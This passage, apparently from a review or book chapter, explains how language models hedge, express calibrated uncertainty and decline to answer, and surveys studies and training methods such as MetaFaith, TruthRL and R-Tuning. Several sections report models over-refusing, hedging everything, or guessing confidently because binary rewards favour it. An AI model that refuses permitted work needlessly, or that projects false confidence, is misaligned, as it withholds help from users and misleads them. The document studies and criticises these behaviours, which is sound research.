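OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec roughly rank outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI also tells its models to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and to be more careful when a single error could cause serious harm.

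Kalai and colleagues call the ranking vague, and the museum example shows why. The invented payoffs follow OpenAI's order at every positive value of L, because 1 is better than 0.7, which is better than 0, −0.3L and −L. But as L rises, the best reply changes from a plain answer to a hedge and then to declining. To choose the best reply, a model therefore needs information about how far apart the outcomes are, as well as their order.

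Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives no such ranking. It describes calibration as part of honesty, which means Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also doesn't regard an unhelpful reply as automatically safe, and it criticizes needless caveats and deliberately vague answers given only to avoid controversy.

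The two companies want similar behaviour but give different kinds of guidance. OpenAI explicitly ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, which is useful when a model has to choose between them. Anthropic's emphasis on the downsides of caution is more useful when a model tends to add a warning to every reply. Neither document gives a numerical threshold, and a single number would be wrong for most users, so the model still has to judge the stakes in each conversation.

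### Declining from ignorance and declining for safety

A model may also decline when it is quite sure of the answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, gives three reasons for not answering. The question may be unanswerable, the model may lack confidence in its answer, or the question or answer may conflict with human values such as safety, privacy and fairness.

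They give each reason a score between 0 and 1. For a question x and a possible answer y, a(x) measures whether the question can be answered, c(x, y) measures the model's confidence, and h measures how well the question and answer fit human values. The degree of abstention r(x, y) is then

- 1, if any of the three scores is 0
- 0, if all three scores are 1
- M(a, c, h) in all other cases

An r of 1 means full abstention, and an r of 0 means the model simply answers. The system's designer chooses the rule M, such as a weighted average or a set of thresholds.

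Almost every real question falls under M, so how the scores are combined matters a great deal. Suppose someone asks for a private person's home address. The question is answerable (0.9) and the model is confident (0.9), but the request fits badly with privacy (0.05). The average is 0.62, which makes the request look moderately acceptable. If the designer used the lowest score instead (0.05), the model would decline. Averaging is dangerous here because high confidence can offset the low score of a harmful request.

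The formula has no separate term for how serious an error would be. A designer could make the confidence threshold in M depend on this, so that the model needs 50% confidence for a trivia question and 90% for a question about a drug dose.

Wen and colleagues use "abstention" about as broadly as AbstentionBench does, to cover flat refusals, cautious answers with a disclaimer, and replies that present several views without choosing one. They use "partial abstention" for mixed replies such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..."

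Declining for safety differs from declining out of ignorance because confidence has the opposite effect. If a user asks for the date of a battle, a model should be more willing to answer as its confidence rises. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent, a correct answer is more dangerous than a wrong one. It would do more harm than good, so no level of confidence justifies giving it, and a model that is more likely to be correct has more reason to decline.

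The two also call for different explanations. A model that doesn't know the date can say so and suggest where to look. One that declines for safety shouldn't claim ignorance, because that would be false and might send the user to look elsewhere. Conversely, if a model that doesn't know a drug's side effects says it can't discuss them for safety reasons, the user may conclude that they are alarming.

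Many medical and legal questions that look like safety cases are risky because a wrong answer could do serious harm. Learning the correct dose of a common painkiller harms nobody, but the model may give the wrong dose. It can reduce that risk by checking a source, asking about the patient or hedging. If it declines every such question, it withholds correct answers as well as wrong ones.

### Objections to guessing at the stakes

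One objection is that a model should not decide how much risk a user takes. An adult who asks for a best guess may have good reasons, and a chatbot that withholds it for the user's protection is being paternalistic. The life-advice experiment shows how easily this can happen. One user said that their partner constantly humiliated and controlled them, and asked whether to leave. Cahyono and Subramanian gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a lower safety score partly because it told users in clearly abusive relationships to leave. Their scoring favoured questions that help users explore their own feelings. They present this as respect for the user's autonomy, but a person who asks for a direct answer and gets only questions could reasonably feel that the model was ignoring what they wanted.

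This objection is weakened by the fact that a model can't avoid making some assumption about the stakes. If it answers everything plainly, it treats every error as minor, including the teacher's. The objection works better against declining than against hedging, because a hedged answer gives the user both the information and the doubt, and leaves the decision to them. The teacher can accept a risk to her own afternoon more easily than a risk to forty pupils, so a model should also accept an explicit request for a best guess unless a mistake would hurt someone else.

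Another objection is that models judge stakes too poorly to be relied on. Kalai and colleagues considered basing penalties on real-world harm but rejected this as impractical for tests, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users, and they feared developers would never agree on the right penalties. They therefore prefer to state the threshold in the question. The experiments with implied stakes strengthen this objection, especially if anxious users get less information about risk.

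In an ordinary conversation, a model often needs only a rough estimate of L. In the museum example, hedging is better than either answering plainly or declining for any L between about 0.64 and 3.5, so a model that estimates L as 1 when the true value is 3 will still correctly choose to hedge.

When the stakes are unclear, the model can use the average of the plausible values of L, because each reply's expected score is linear in L. Suppose nine in ten people who ask about the museum are merely curious, with L at 0.2, and the tenth is a teacher, with L at 9. The average L is then 1.08. Hedging scores 0.29 on average and answering plainly scores 0.17, so the model should hedge for everyone.

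Under that policy, nine people get a slightly less useful answer, worth 0.40 to each of them instead of 0.52, so that the teacher's expected loss falls from 3.00 to 0.66. Critics of cautious chatbots often object on behalf of people like these nine, and they have a point if the model could easily have told the nine apart from the teacher. Asking "Are you planning a visit?" might be enough to tell them apart, but at these stakes most of the nine would rather get a plain answer than a question.

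## Wording a qualified answer

A model can qualify the same answer in different ways. Asked when a bridge opened, it could reply "I think it was 1851", "According to the parish website, 1851" or "Around 1850". Each hedge gives the reader a different reason for doubt.

### Four ways to qualify a claim

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) draws on linguistics to classify fifty expressions of certainty and uncertainty. Plausibility shields, such as "I think", weaken the speaker's commitment without changing the claim. Approximators, such as "around", loosen the claim itself. Evidentials show where the information came from and can strengthen a claim ("according to *Nature*") or weaken it ("allegedly").

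A speaker can also name what would change the answer, as in "1851, if you mean the stone bridge". Zhou's classification doesn't include this device, but Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, explain why models need it. A confidence score doesn't show why a model is unsure, so they want the wording to show it, with "It depends on what you meant" for an ambiguous question and "I do not recall" for a gap in knowledge.

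The best device therefore depends on why the model is unsure.

| Reason for doubt | Suitable wording | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model isn't sure it has the right date | "I think it opened in 1851" | Look it up |
| The date comes from one source | "According to the parish website, 1851" | Judge the source |
| The model is sure of the period but not the year | "Around 1850" | Use the answer, if the period is enough |
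| The question lacks a detail | "1851, if you mean the stone bridge" | Confirm or correct the detail |

Making a claim less precise makes an error less likely, while adding "I think" makes an error less harmful by warning the reader. If a bridge opened in 1849, "around 1850" is true, but "I think it opened in 1851" gives the wrong year. Naming a source the model hasn't consulted has neither benefit. Adding "according to the parish website" to a date from memory makes a guess look better supported than it is.

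Other expressions make a claim stronger. Boosters such as "undoubtedly" do this openly. Factive verbs such as "realize" presuppose that the claim is true, since nobody can realize that the bridge opened in 1851 unless it did.

A model can learn to write fluent expressions of certainty without learning when they are justified. Zhou and colleagues showed this with GPT-3, which is now long out of date. They gave it trivia questions followed by the start of an answer, such as "I think it's..." or "I'm certain it's...", and had it finish the sentence. Across four sets of questions, it was right 47% of the time after weakening phrases and 40% of the time after strengthening ones. After "I'm 90% sure it's...", it was right on 57% of the questions in one set.

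### What a reader can infer from "probably"

The Rational Speech Act framework, used earlier to explain why "Somewhere in the South of France" suggests that the speaker doesn't know the town, also applies to hedges. Suppose a speaker's confidence in an answer is 0.3, 0.7 or 0.95, and a listener considers these equally likely before hearing the hedge. "Possibly" fits all three levels, "probably" fits the upper two, and "certainly" fits only 0.95.

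A literal listener, written L₀, rules out the levels that a word doesn't fit and divides the probability evenly among the rest:

| Word | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "possibly" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| "probably" | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "certainly" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The speaker wants a word that will lead this listener to the right level. In the version that Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015) set out in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, the utility of a word u for a speaker with confidence s is

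U(u | s) = log L₀(s | u) − c(u)

where c(u) is the effort of saying the word. The speaker then chooses words with probability

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(λ × U(u | s))

The number λ measures the speaker's rationality, or how reliably they choose the most useful word. If λ is 1 and no word takes effort, the formula reduces to S₁(u | s) ∝ L₀(s | u), so the speaker chooses each word with probability proportional to its entry in the table column for state s.

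At a confidence of 0.7, "possibly" has a weight of 1/3 and "probably" has a weight of 1/2. The speaker therefore says "probably" with a probability of (1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2), or 3/5. At 0.95, "certainly" is also available with a weight of 1, so the probability of saying "probably" falls to (1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2 + 1), or 3/11. At 0.3, the speaker can say only "possibly".

A pragmatic listener, L₁, works backwards from these choices. Because the three levels were equally likely beforehand, they cancel out, and

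L₁(0.7 | "probably") = (3/5) / (3/5 + 3/11) = 11/16, or about 69%

On hearing "probably", the literal listener is undecided between 0.7 and 0.95, but the pragmatic listener favours 0.7 because a speaker who was 95% sure would often have said "certainly". Hearing "possibly" raises the probability that the speaker's confidence is 0.3 from 33% to 63%, although the word literally fits all three levels. These inferences get stronger if the speaker chooses words more carefully. With λ at 4, a pragmatic listener who hears "probably" gives 0.7 a probability of 93%.

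The inference only works if the speaker uses different words at different levels of confidence. Suppose a model says "probably" in every answer. The probability of the word is then 1 at every level, so a listener who has noticed the habit learns nothing from the hedge and still assigns each level the original probability of one in three.

A listener who hasn't noticed is worse off, because they will rule out 0.3 and estimate the model's confidence at about 78% on average, when it is 65%. The model gives a third of the answers less than an even chance of being right, and the listener can't tell which ones. The habit also makes the model's best answers look weaker than they are.

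Yona and colleagues make the same objection to uniform hedging, which is as uninformative as the forecaster's constant 30%. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is true and may remind new users to be careful, but it appears under both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help users tell them apart. If a model hedges only when it has reason to, its unhedged answers become informative too.

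The example assumes that the speaker and listener agree on which levels "probably" fits. Bergen and colleagues also develop a version in which both start out unsure what the words literally mean and work it out by reasoning about each other. This version is closer to a real reader's position, because people disagree widely about what words for probability mean.

### How people take hedges

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. If a model is 40% sure of a claim and correctly calls it "possible", one reader might therefore think the claim unlikely while another is nearly convinced.

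The event being described also affects how people interpret a probability phrase. In a 1986 study by Wallsten and colleagues, participants took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. This is partly reasonable, since listeners should combine what a speaker says with what they already know. Later researchers held frequency constant and found that people took phrases to mean a higher probability when the consequences were more severe. A patient may therefore read a higher probability into "It's possible that this is serious" than into "It's possible that this is a cold sore".

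*"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) notes that readings of these phrases also vary across subjects and cultures, so no single table can convert them into percentages for everyone. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that bilingual participants, deciding whether to rely on answers with different expressions of confidence, relied heavily on models in every language tested, but the degree varied significantly between languages. A developer who tunes hedges for English speakers can't assume that a translated hedge will have the same effect.

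The effect of a hedge can also depend on whose doubt it expresses. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the engine, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves, though they still accepted some wrong answers. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Participants may have read the impersonal hedge as a remark about medicine and the personal one as a warning about the system.

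People's estimates can also be far from the model's own. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed participants a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and asked how likely each was to be right. With the model's usual explanations, people overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't improve the answers. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people gave estimates closer to that confidence and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

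Extra length makes an answer seem more certain, a bit like adding "undoubtedly", although no one intended it to. If a model follows a doubtful date with three paragraphs of detail, the detail may cancel out the "I think" at the start.

### Words or numbers

Since people interpret hedges so differently, stating a percentage seems better. A reader who is told "70%" can compare it with the certainty their decision requires, and a researcher can check whether such answers are right seven times in ten. Words are harder to use this way. In the worked example, a teacher who needs to be 90% sure before she books a coach can't tell from "probably" whether the model is that confident.

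One reason for a model to express doubt in words is that people do. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* points out that speakers can rarely work out exact probabilities, and that words let them be approximate about their own doubt. "I'm 72% sure it's left" would sound oddly precise to someone asking a friend for directions. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, cite research suggesting that people judge a model's credibility better and work more accurately with it when it expresses confidence in words rather than numbers.

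A number also implies more precision than most models can deliver. Their stated confidence can be far too high, as it was in the experiments with stated penalties. A reader may assume that the model calculated "89%" from evidence, which "I'm fairly sure" doesn't suggest, so overconfidence is more persuasive when it is expressed as a number.

People are used to hearing that there is a 30% chance of rain, which weakens the objection that numbers are unnatural. But they hear such forecasts often, always about the same kind of event, and from services that check their record. A chatbot could reasonably give a number when the user asks for one or has to compare several risks, provided that its developer has tested the numbers on similar questions. When the user asks for directions, "I think it's left" is enough. A chatbot can also combine words and numbers, as in "probably, perhaps 70%", which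 rules out the widest misreadings of "probably" without claiming much precision.

### Matching the words to accuracy or to confidence

An answer is linguistically calibrated if the confidence it expresses matches its chance of being right. Sabrina Mielke and colleagues introduced the idea for chatbots in 2022. They used a chatbot's internal activations to predict whether its answer would be right, and then had it express a matching degree of confidence. In 2024, Neil Band and colleagues extended the idea to longer texts, defining a text as linguistically calibrated if it enables readers to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They used simulated readers to train a model to write such texts.

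In 2024, Gal Yona and co-authors proposed a different target, now called faithful uncertainty, which requires the wording to match the model's own confidence, whether or not that confidence is accurate. Suppose a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten, but answers of this kind are right only 60% of the time. The faithful wording would be "almost certainly", even though "probably" would be better calibrated.

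Yona, Geva and Matias defend matching the model's confidence as a more achievable goal than indicating whether an answer is right, which is what readers want to know. To be faithful, a model needs only a signal of how likely it is to contradict itself if asked again, which depends on the model alone. Being accurate about its errors would require distinguishing them from its right answers, which even good confidence scores do imperfectly.

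In one simulation, a well-calibrated model is wrong on 25% of questions, and its confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28%, and the loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above. A model that hedges can instead give all its answers and mark the doubtful ones.

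Yona and colleagues go further and redefine a hallucination as a confident error, so that a wrong answer with a suitable hedge counts as a hypothesis. This is a sensible way to describe what users resent, but it shouldn't be used to claim that a model makes fewer errors, because a wrong dose is still wrong when it is hedged. As the museum example showed, declining is better than hedging when an error would be serious enough. Faithfulness also doesn't correct a misconception that the model repeats every time. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and expect that only better knowledge will remove them.

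Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers and may take hedging for incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that a hedge can be limited to one part of an answer, such as a date or a line of code, and needn't interrupt the rest.

### How faithful models are

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured faithfulness in 16 models on ten sets of questions. They split each reply into claims. A judge model rated from 0 to 1 how decisive each claim sounded, and the share of 20 further replies that agreed with the claim served as the model's confidence. For a reply with N claims,

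faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

One of their examples is "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". Suppose all 20 further replies support the first claim and 12 of them support the date, so the confidences are 1 and 0.6. If the judge rates the claims' decisiveness at 1 and 0.5, faithfulness is 1 − (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.95. Without "possibly", the date's decisiveness rises to 1 and faithfulness falls to 0.80.

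To score a model on a whole dataset, the researchers sort its replies into ten bands by confidence and average the results across the bands. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, mostly because they sounded certain regardless of their confidence. With the best simple instruction for each dataset, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62. Methods for making confidence match accuracy didn't reliably help and sometimes lowered scores sharply. One, which has the model state facts and reflect on them first, lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on a set of trivia questions from 0.57 to 0.21.

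MetaFaith improves the instructions by having a language model draft a system prompt that describes the answering model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score on the same trivia from 0.57 to 0.75, and human annotators preferred replies produced with MetaFaith to those produced with a simple instruction 83% of the time.

A model can get a fairly high faithfulness score even if its hedges carry no information. According to *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), a score of 1 means perfect faithfulness, 0.5 means that decisiveness is unrelated to confidence, and 0 means that they are exactly reversed. A model that always sounds certain does score 0.5, because its faithfulness in each band equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 across the bands. But a model that sounds exactly half sure of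 everything scores 0.75, as much as GPT-4o-mini with MetaFaith, because its decisiveness differs from its confidence by 0.25 on average.

The score alone can't show whether MetaFaith produces blanket hedging. When Liu and colleagues removed the description of the model's self-awareness and kept the examples of hedges, four models retained between half and just over three quarters of their improvement. Some of the benefit may therefore come from hedging more, rather than from hedging at the right moments. The annotators' preference is better evidence than the score that readers benefit.

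Liu and Cohan tested whether models use hedges consistently, even if they don't use them as people do. If a model used "perhaps" only when its confidence was 90%, people would misread it at first but could learn what it meant. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences containing it. They did this for 13 models on 11 datasets and checked whether the averages still applied to new questions.

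The average confidence linked to each hedge was fairly consistent within a task and less consistent across tasks. For GPT-5, it was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on questions from a different one. A user who had learned how much confidence "likely" indicated in GPT-5's answers on one subject could be misled by the word in another.

Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across tasks, largely because the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as a hedge. With unhedged answers excluded, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. Readers can learn something from whether these models hedge, but much less from which hedge they choose.

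Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith-style prompt on four models, and the confidence levels behind different hedges moved closer together in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread relative to the average fell from 0.29 to 0.13. A prompt can raise a model's faithfulness score while making its hedges harder to tell apart, which adds to the concern about blanket hedging.

Studies disagree on whether reasoning models, which write out their doubts, express confidence better than other models. Yona and colleagues cite two studies in which they did. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning training alone did not make models more faithful, and that MetaFaith-style prompts mostly failed to help reasoning models. It scored each step of the written reasoning instead of only the final answer, which may explain part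 of the disagreement.

Their results also depend heavily on how researchers measure confidence. On an extremely hard exam, the reasoning model QwQ-32B got 11% of the answers right. Its average confidence was 0.82 when measured from its internal activations, 0.70 from agreement among resampled steps, and 0.61 from its token probabilities. Its wording had an average decisiveness of 0.55. The wording therefore conveyed slightly or considerably less confidence than the model had, depending on the method, but all three methods put its confidence far above its accuracy. Individual steps can be right when the final answer is wrong, but a reader who judged the answer by the tone of the reasoning would be badly misled.

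### Making an answer less specific until it is reliable

A model can make a claim less precise instead of adding doubt to it. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme's *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* turns this into a procedure with a statistical guarantee. It treats each answer as a set of possibilities. "Los Angeles" allows one, "a coastal city" allows many, and "I don't know" allows all, which makes abstention the least precise answer.

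The question "What is the largest US city?" is their example, but the counts and thresholds below are invented to show how the procedure works.

1. The model answers the question 100 times. Another language model groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "LA" and "Los Angeles". Say that 45 answers name Los Angeles, 35 name New York and 20 name Chicago.
2. The most common answer, Los Angeles, forms the first set and covers 45% of the samples.
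3. A language model adds the answer most similar to those already in the set. If it picks New York, because both cities are on the coast, the second set covers 80%. Adding Chicago brings the third set to 100%.
4. For each set, a language model writes a claim that is true of every answer in the set and false of those outside it. The three claims might be "Los Angeles", "a city on the sea coast" and "a major city".
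5. The developer runs the same steps on questions with known answers and finds what share of the samples a set must cover for its claim to be right often enough. If the share is 70%, the system gives the first claim whose set covers at least 70%, which is "a city on the sea coast".

New York is the largest US city by population, so the model's top answer is wrong and the vaguer one is right. The vaguer answer is also right if the user meant area, since the largest city by area is Sitka, on the coast of Alaska.

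Step 3 orders answers by similarity because a set of unrelated answers is hard to describe. A model asked when Brexit happened might usually answer 2020, sometimes 2016 and occasionally 2019. The procedure adds 2019 before 2016, even though 2016 is more common, because "2019 or 2020" is a natural claim.

In step 4, language models tended to ignore answers they identified as false, so Jiang and colleagues presented the answers as the beliefs of someone who makes mistakes and asked for a summary of what that person believes. In a small manual check of the summaries, an annotator picked the answers that fit each claim. Of the answers picked, 81% belonged to the set the claim summarized, and the annotator picked 91% of the answers in those sets. A vaguer claim can therefore miss an answer it should cover, and be wrong where a more precise one was right.

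For this reason, step 5 uses Learn-Then-Test, a method that doesn't assume vaguer claims are always safer. It tests each possible threshold separately on the calibration questions and keeps those shown, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, to have an acceptably low error rate. As with conformal abstention, the guarantee applies only on average.

Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure with Llama 3 8B on SimpleQA and on real Google queries. When they asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model's first answer, Kyiv, was wrong. The vaguer answer "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, but removing "central or eastern" made it correct. On SimpleQA, the procedure made the model much more accurate than abstaining did, and at the vaguer settings more accurate than GPT-4o, a far stronger model.

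The comparison with GPT-4o favors the method, because a vague answer counts as right if it is relevant and consistent with the true one, while GPT-4o was trying to name the exact answer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff by measuring how much information the claims provide, which fell steadily as the claims became vaguer. The comparison with abstention is fairer, since a user learns more from "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" than from no answer.

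Whether a vaguer answer tells the user enough depends on the question. Dates, quantities and places can be loosened gradually, and "around 1850" or "in Ukraine" may be all that someone needs. Names are harder to loosen. In the manual check, the annotator had to set aside two questions about people because the vaguer claims relied on matters of opinion, such as whether a surname is traditional. Someone who asks for the largest city wants a name and would find "a city on the sea coast" evasive. When only two answers are likely, "Los Angeles or New York, but I'm not sure which" is more useful and covers the same samples.

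The full procedure also takes a lot of computation, because each question requires 100 answers and several further calls to a language model. Jiang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 3,800 examples of claims and their vaguer versions to rewrite a claim in one step. On biographies, the fine-tuned models made the claims more accurate and followed the requested level of confidence better than the original model.

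### Three answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when their village's stone bridge opened, and mentions that they are ordering a plaque. The model gives 1851 in 60% of its samples, and nearly all the others fall between 1848 and 1853. It could reply in any of these ways:

- **Overconfident:** "The bridge opened in 1851."
- **Over-hedged:** "I may be mistaken, but it's possible that the bridge might have opened at some point in the nineteenth century. Please consult a qualified historian."
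- **Well qualified:** "Around 1850. I think it was 1851, but I'm not sure of the exact year, so check the parish records before you order the plaque."

The overconfident reply gives the model's most likely answer, 1851, but the user can't tell that the model would have named a different year 40% of the time, so they may well have that date carved in stone.

The over-hedged reply expresses doubt about the century, which the model is sure of, and leaves out the year, which the user needs. It is even less faithful than the overconfident "1851". If a judge rated the hedged reply's decisiveness at 0.3 and the model's confidence in the century was close to 1, the reply's faithfulness would be about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for "1851". Its advice would fit any question about the past, so it doesn't help the user find this date.

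The well-qualified reply states the period plainly and uses "I think" only for the year. It mentions the plaque, because the plaque makes the exact year important, and names a record that could establish the year. If the user had only wanted to settle an argument with a neighbour, "Around 1850, probably 1851" would have been enough.

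## Training a model to make these judgements

A model will write suitably hedged answers only if its training makes them more likely than confident guesses. Much of its later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies, a scoring rule rates them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones. How the model learns to express doubt therefore depends on how the rule scores such replies, and the usual rules give them low scores.

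### Why ordinary training teaches guessing

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers (their Observation 1).

1. An abstention always scores 0, so its expected score is 0.
2. Every question has at least one right answer among a finite number of possible replies. The model may not know which reply is right, but the probabilities it gives to the replies being right must add up to at least 1.
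3. At least one reply therefore has a probability above 0 of being right. Its expected score is also above 0, so it beats abstaining.

Guessing a birthday the model has never seen earns an average of 1/365 of a point, which is still more than the zero for not answering. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still scores better whenever the search fails.

The same logic applies when developers use such a rule as a training reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for everything else. When the model could read search results, it abstained on about 8% of the test questions before training and on 0.2% afterwards.

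Many replies can't be checked against a correct answer, so developers also train on people's preferences. Raters pick the reply they prefer from each pair, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its scores then guide reinforcement learning. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined how one reward model scored expressions of confidence. Plain statements averaged 4.03, those with a strengthening phrase such as "I'm certain" averaged 0.82, and those with a weakening phrase such as "I think" averaged −1.86.

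The raters' own choices showed a similar pattern. They marked down weakening phrases but didn't favour strengthening ones. Models trained on human preferences used more strengthening phrases than weakening ones, while base models and models fine-tuned only on instructions did the reverse. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites a 2025 study that found a bias towards certainty in both a reward model and a language model trained directly on preferences.

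A preference for plain statements does harm when raters apply it to answers that deserve a hedge. Raters who can't check an answer can't tell whether it deserves one, so the model learns that expressing doubt lowers its score whether or not the doubt is justified.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The simplest remedy is to show a model examples of admitting ignorance. Several groups tried this in 2024, and the best-known method is R-Tuning. Wei and colleagues built their own version to compare with TruthRL:

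1. The model answers each training question 256 times.
2. If none of the answers is right, the researchers replace the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". Otherwise they keep the correct answer.
3. They fine-tune the model on the result.

This is a very low threshold for "known". A model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly will get at least one of 256 answers right about 92% of the time, so the question will usually count as known, and fine-tuning will teach the model to answer it.

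The method can also make a model abstain too often. "I don't know" is easy to learn and overuse because it appears with many questions, while each right answer appears with only one. The training also never compares an answer with an abstention on the same question, so it doesn't teach the model what is lost by withholding a right answer.

Both faults appeared when Wei and colleagues tested models on new material. After R-Tuning on CRAG, a model abstained on 91.3% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. But after the same training, Llama, given search results to read, abstained on only about 3% of real Google queries and got 47.5% wrong. Whether the training transfers seems to depend heavily on the model and the questions. Kirichenko and colleagues saw a similarly uneven effect when they tracked Tülu 3 through fine-tuning.

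Wei and colleagues used R-Tuning only as a baseline, so a team devoted to it might have got better results. But the method has a basic limit, because whoever prepares the data decides once which questions count as unknown. The model gets no examples in which it should answer a question for one user but abstain on the same question for another.

### Adding a reward for abstaining

TruthRL uses three levels of reward instead of two: 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. To see how this teaches a model when to abstain, it helps to look at the training algorithm, GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of replies. The algorithm then compares each reply's reward r with the rest of the group:

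advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Replies with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose a group contains one right answer, two wrong ones and an abstention, which earns 0. The average reward is −0.25, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. With two right answers, one wrong one and an abstention, the average is 0.25, and the abstention becomes less likely. Training thus pushes the model to abstain when its wrong answers outnumber its right ones, which amounts to a correctness threshold of 50%. With a two-level reward, an abstention and a wrong answer both earn −1, so training doesn't favour either over the other.

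Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. These are the average results for Llama when it had search results to read. The abstention rates are calculated from the other two columns.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
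| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Two-level reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-level reward produced the most right answers, but nearly half of the model's answers were wrong. With TruthRL, about 70% of the answers it gave were right. The tradeoff between avoiding wrong answers and keeping right ones was worse without search results. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

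TruthRL seems to have taught the models to abstain selectively rather than just more often. On CRAG questions that almost no method got right, Llama abstained 84.5% of the time after TruthRL, while the model trained with the two-level reward was wrong nearly every time. TruthRL's training also transferred to GSM8K much better than R-Tuning's did. Accuracy there rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%, and wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%.

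A developer can move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is *a*, a model with probability *p* of being right should answer when its expected reward for answering, *p* − (1 − *p*), is greater than *a*, which means *p* is greater than (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a* with Llama on CRAG. The thresholds and the share of right answers below follow from their figures.

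| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they measured success as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is what a reward of 0 trains the model to maximise. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with 0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with 0 scores 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how the model will be used. Each of these models also has a single threshold fixed during training, so none of them learned to be more careful with the teacher booking a coach than with her curious neighbour.

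### Training on the reasoning as well as the answer

A reward for the final reply doesn't depend on how the model reached it. That matters for reasoning models, which often write down a doubt and then answer anyway. Two papers from 2026 try to correct this by training on the reasoning itself.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) first analysed the responses of 83 human participants to maths and common-sense questions, some of which lacked necessary information. People took about as long over the unanswerable questions as over the answerable ones. Reasoning models tended to write more about the unanswerable ones, although they needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to notice that information was missing.

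The researchers therefore designed a reward, called SURE, that penalizes reasoning after that point. If the reasoning has n sentences and first mentions missing information in sentence k, then

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

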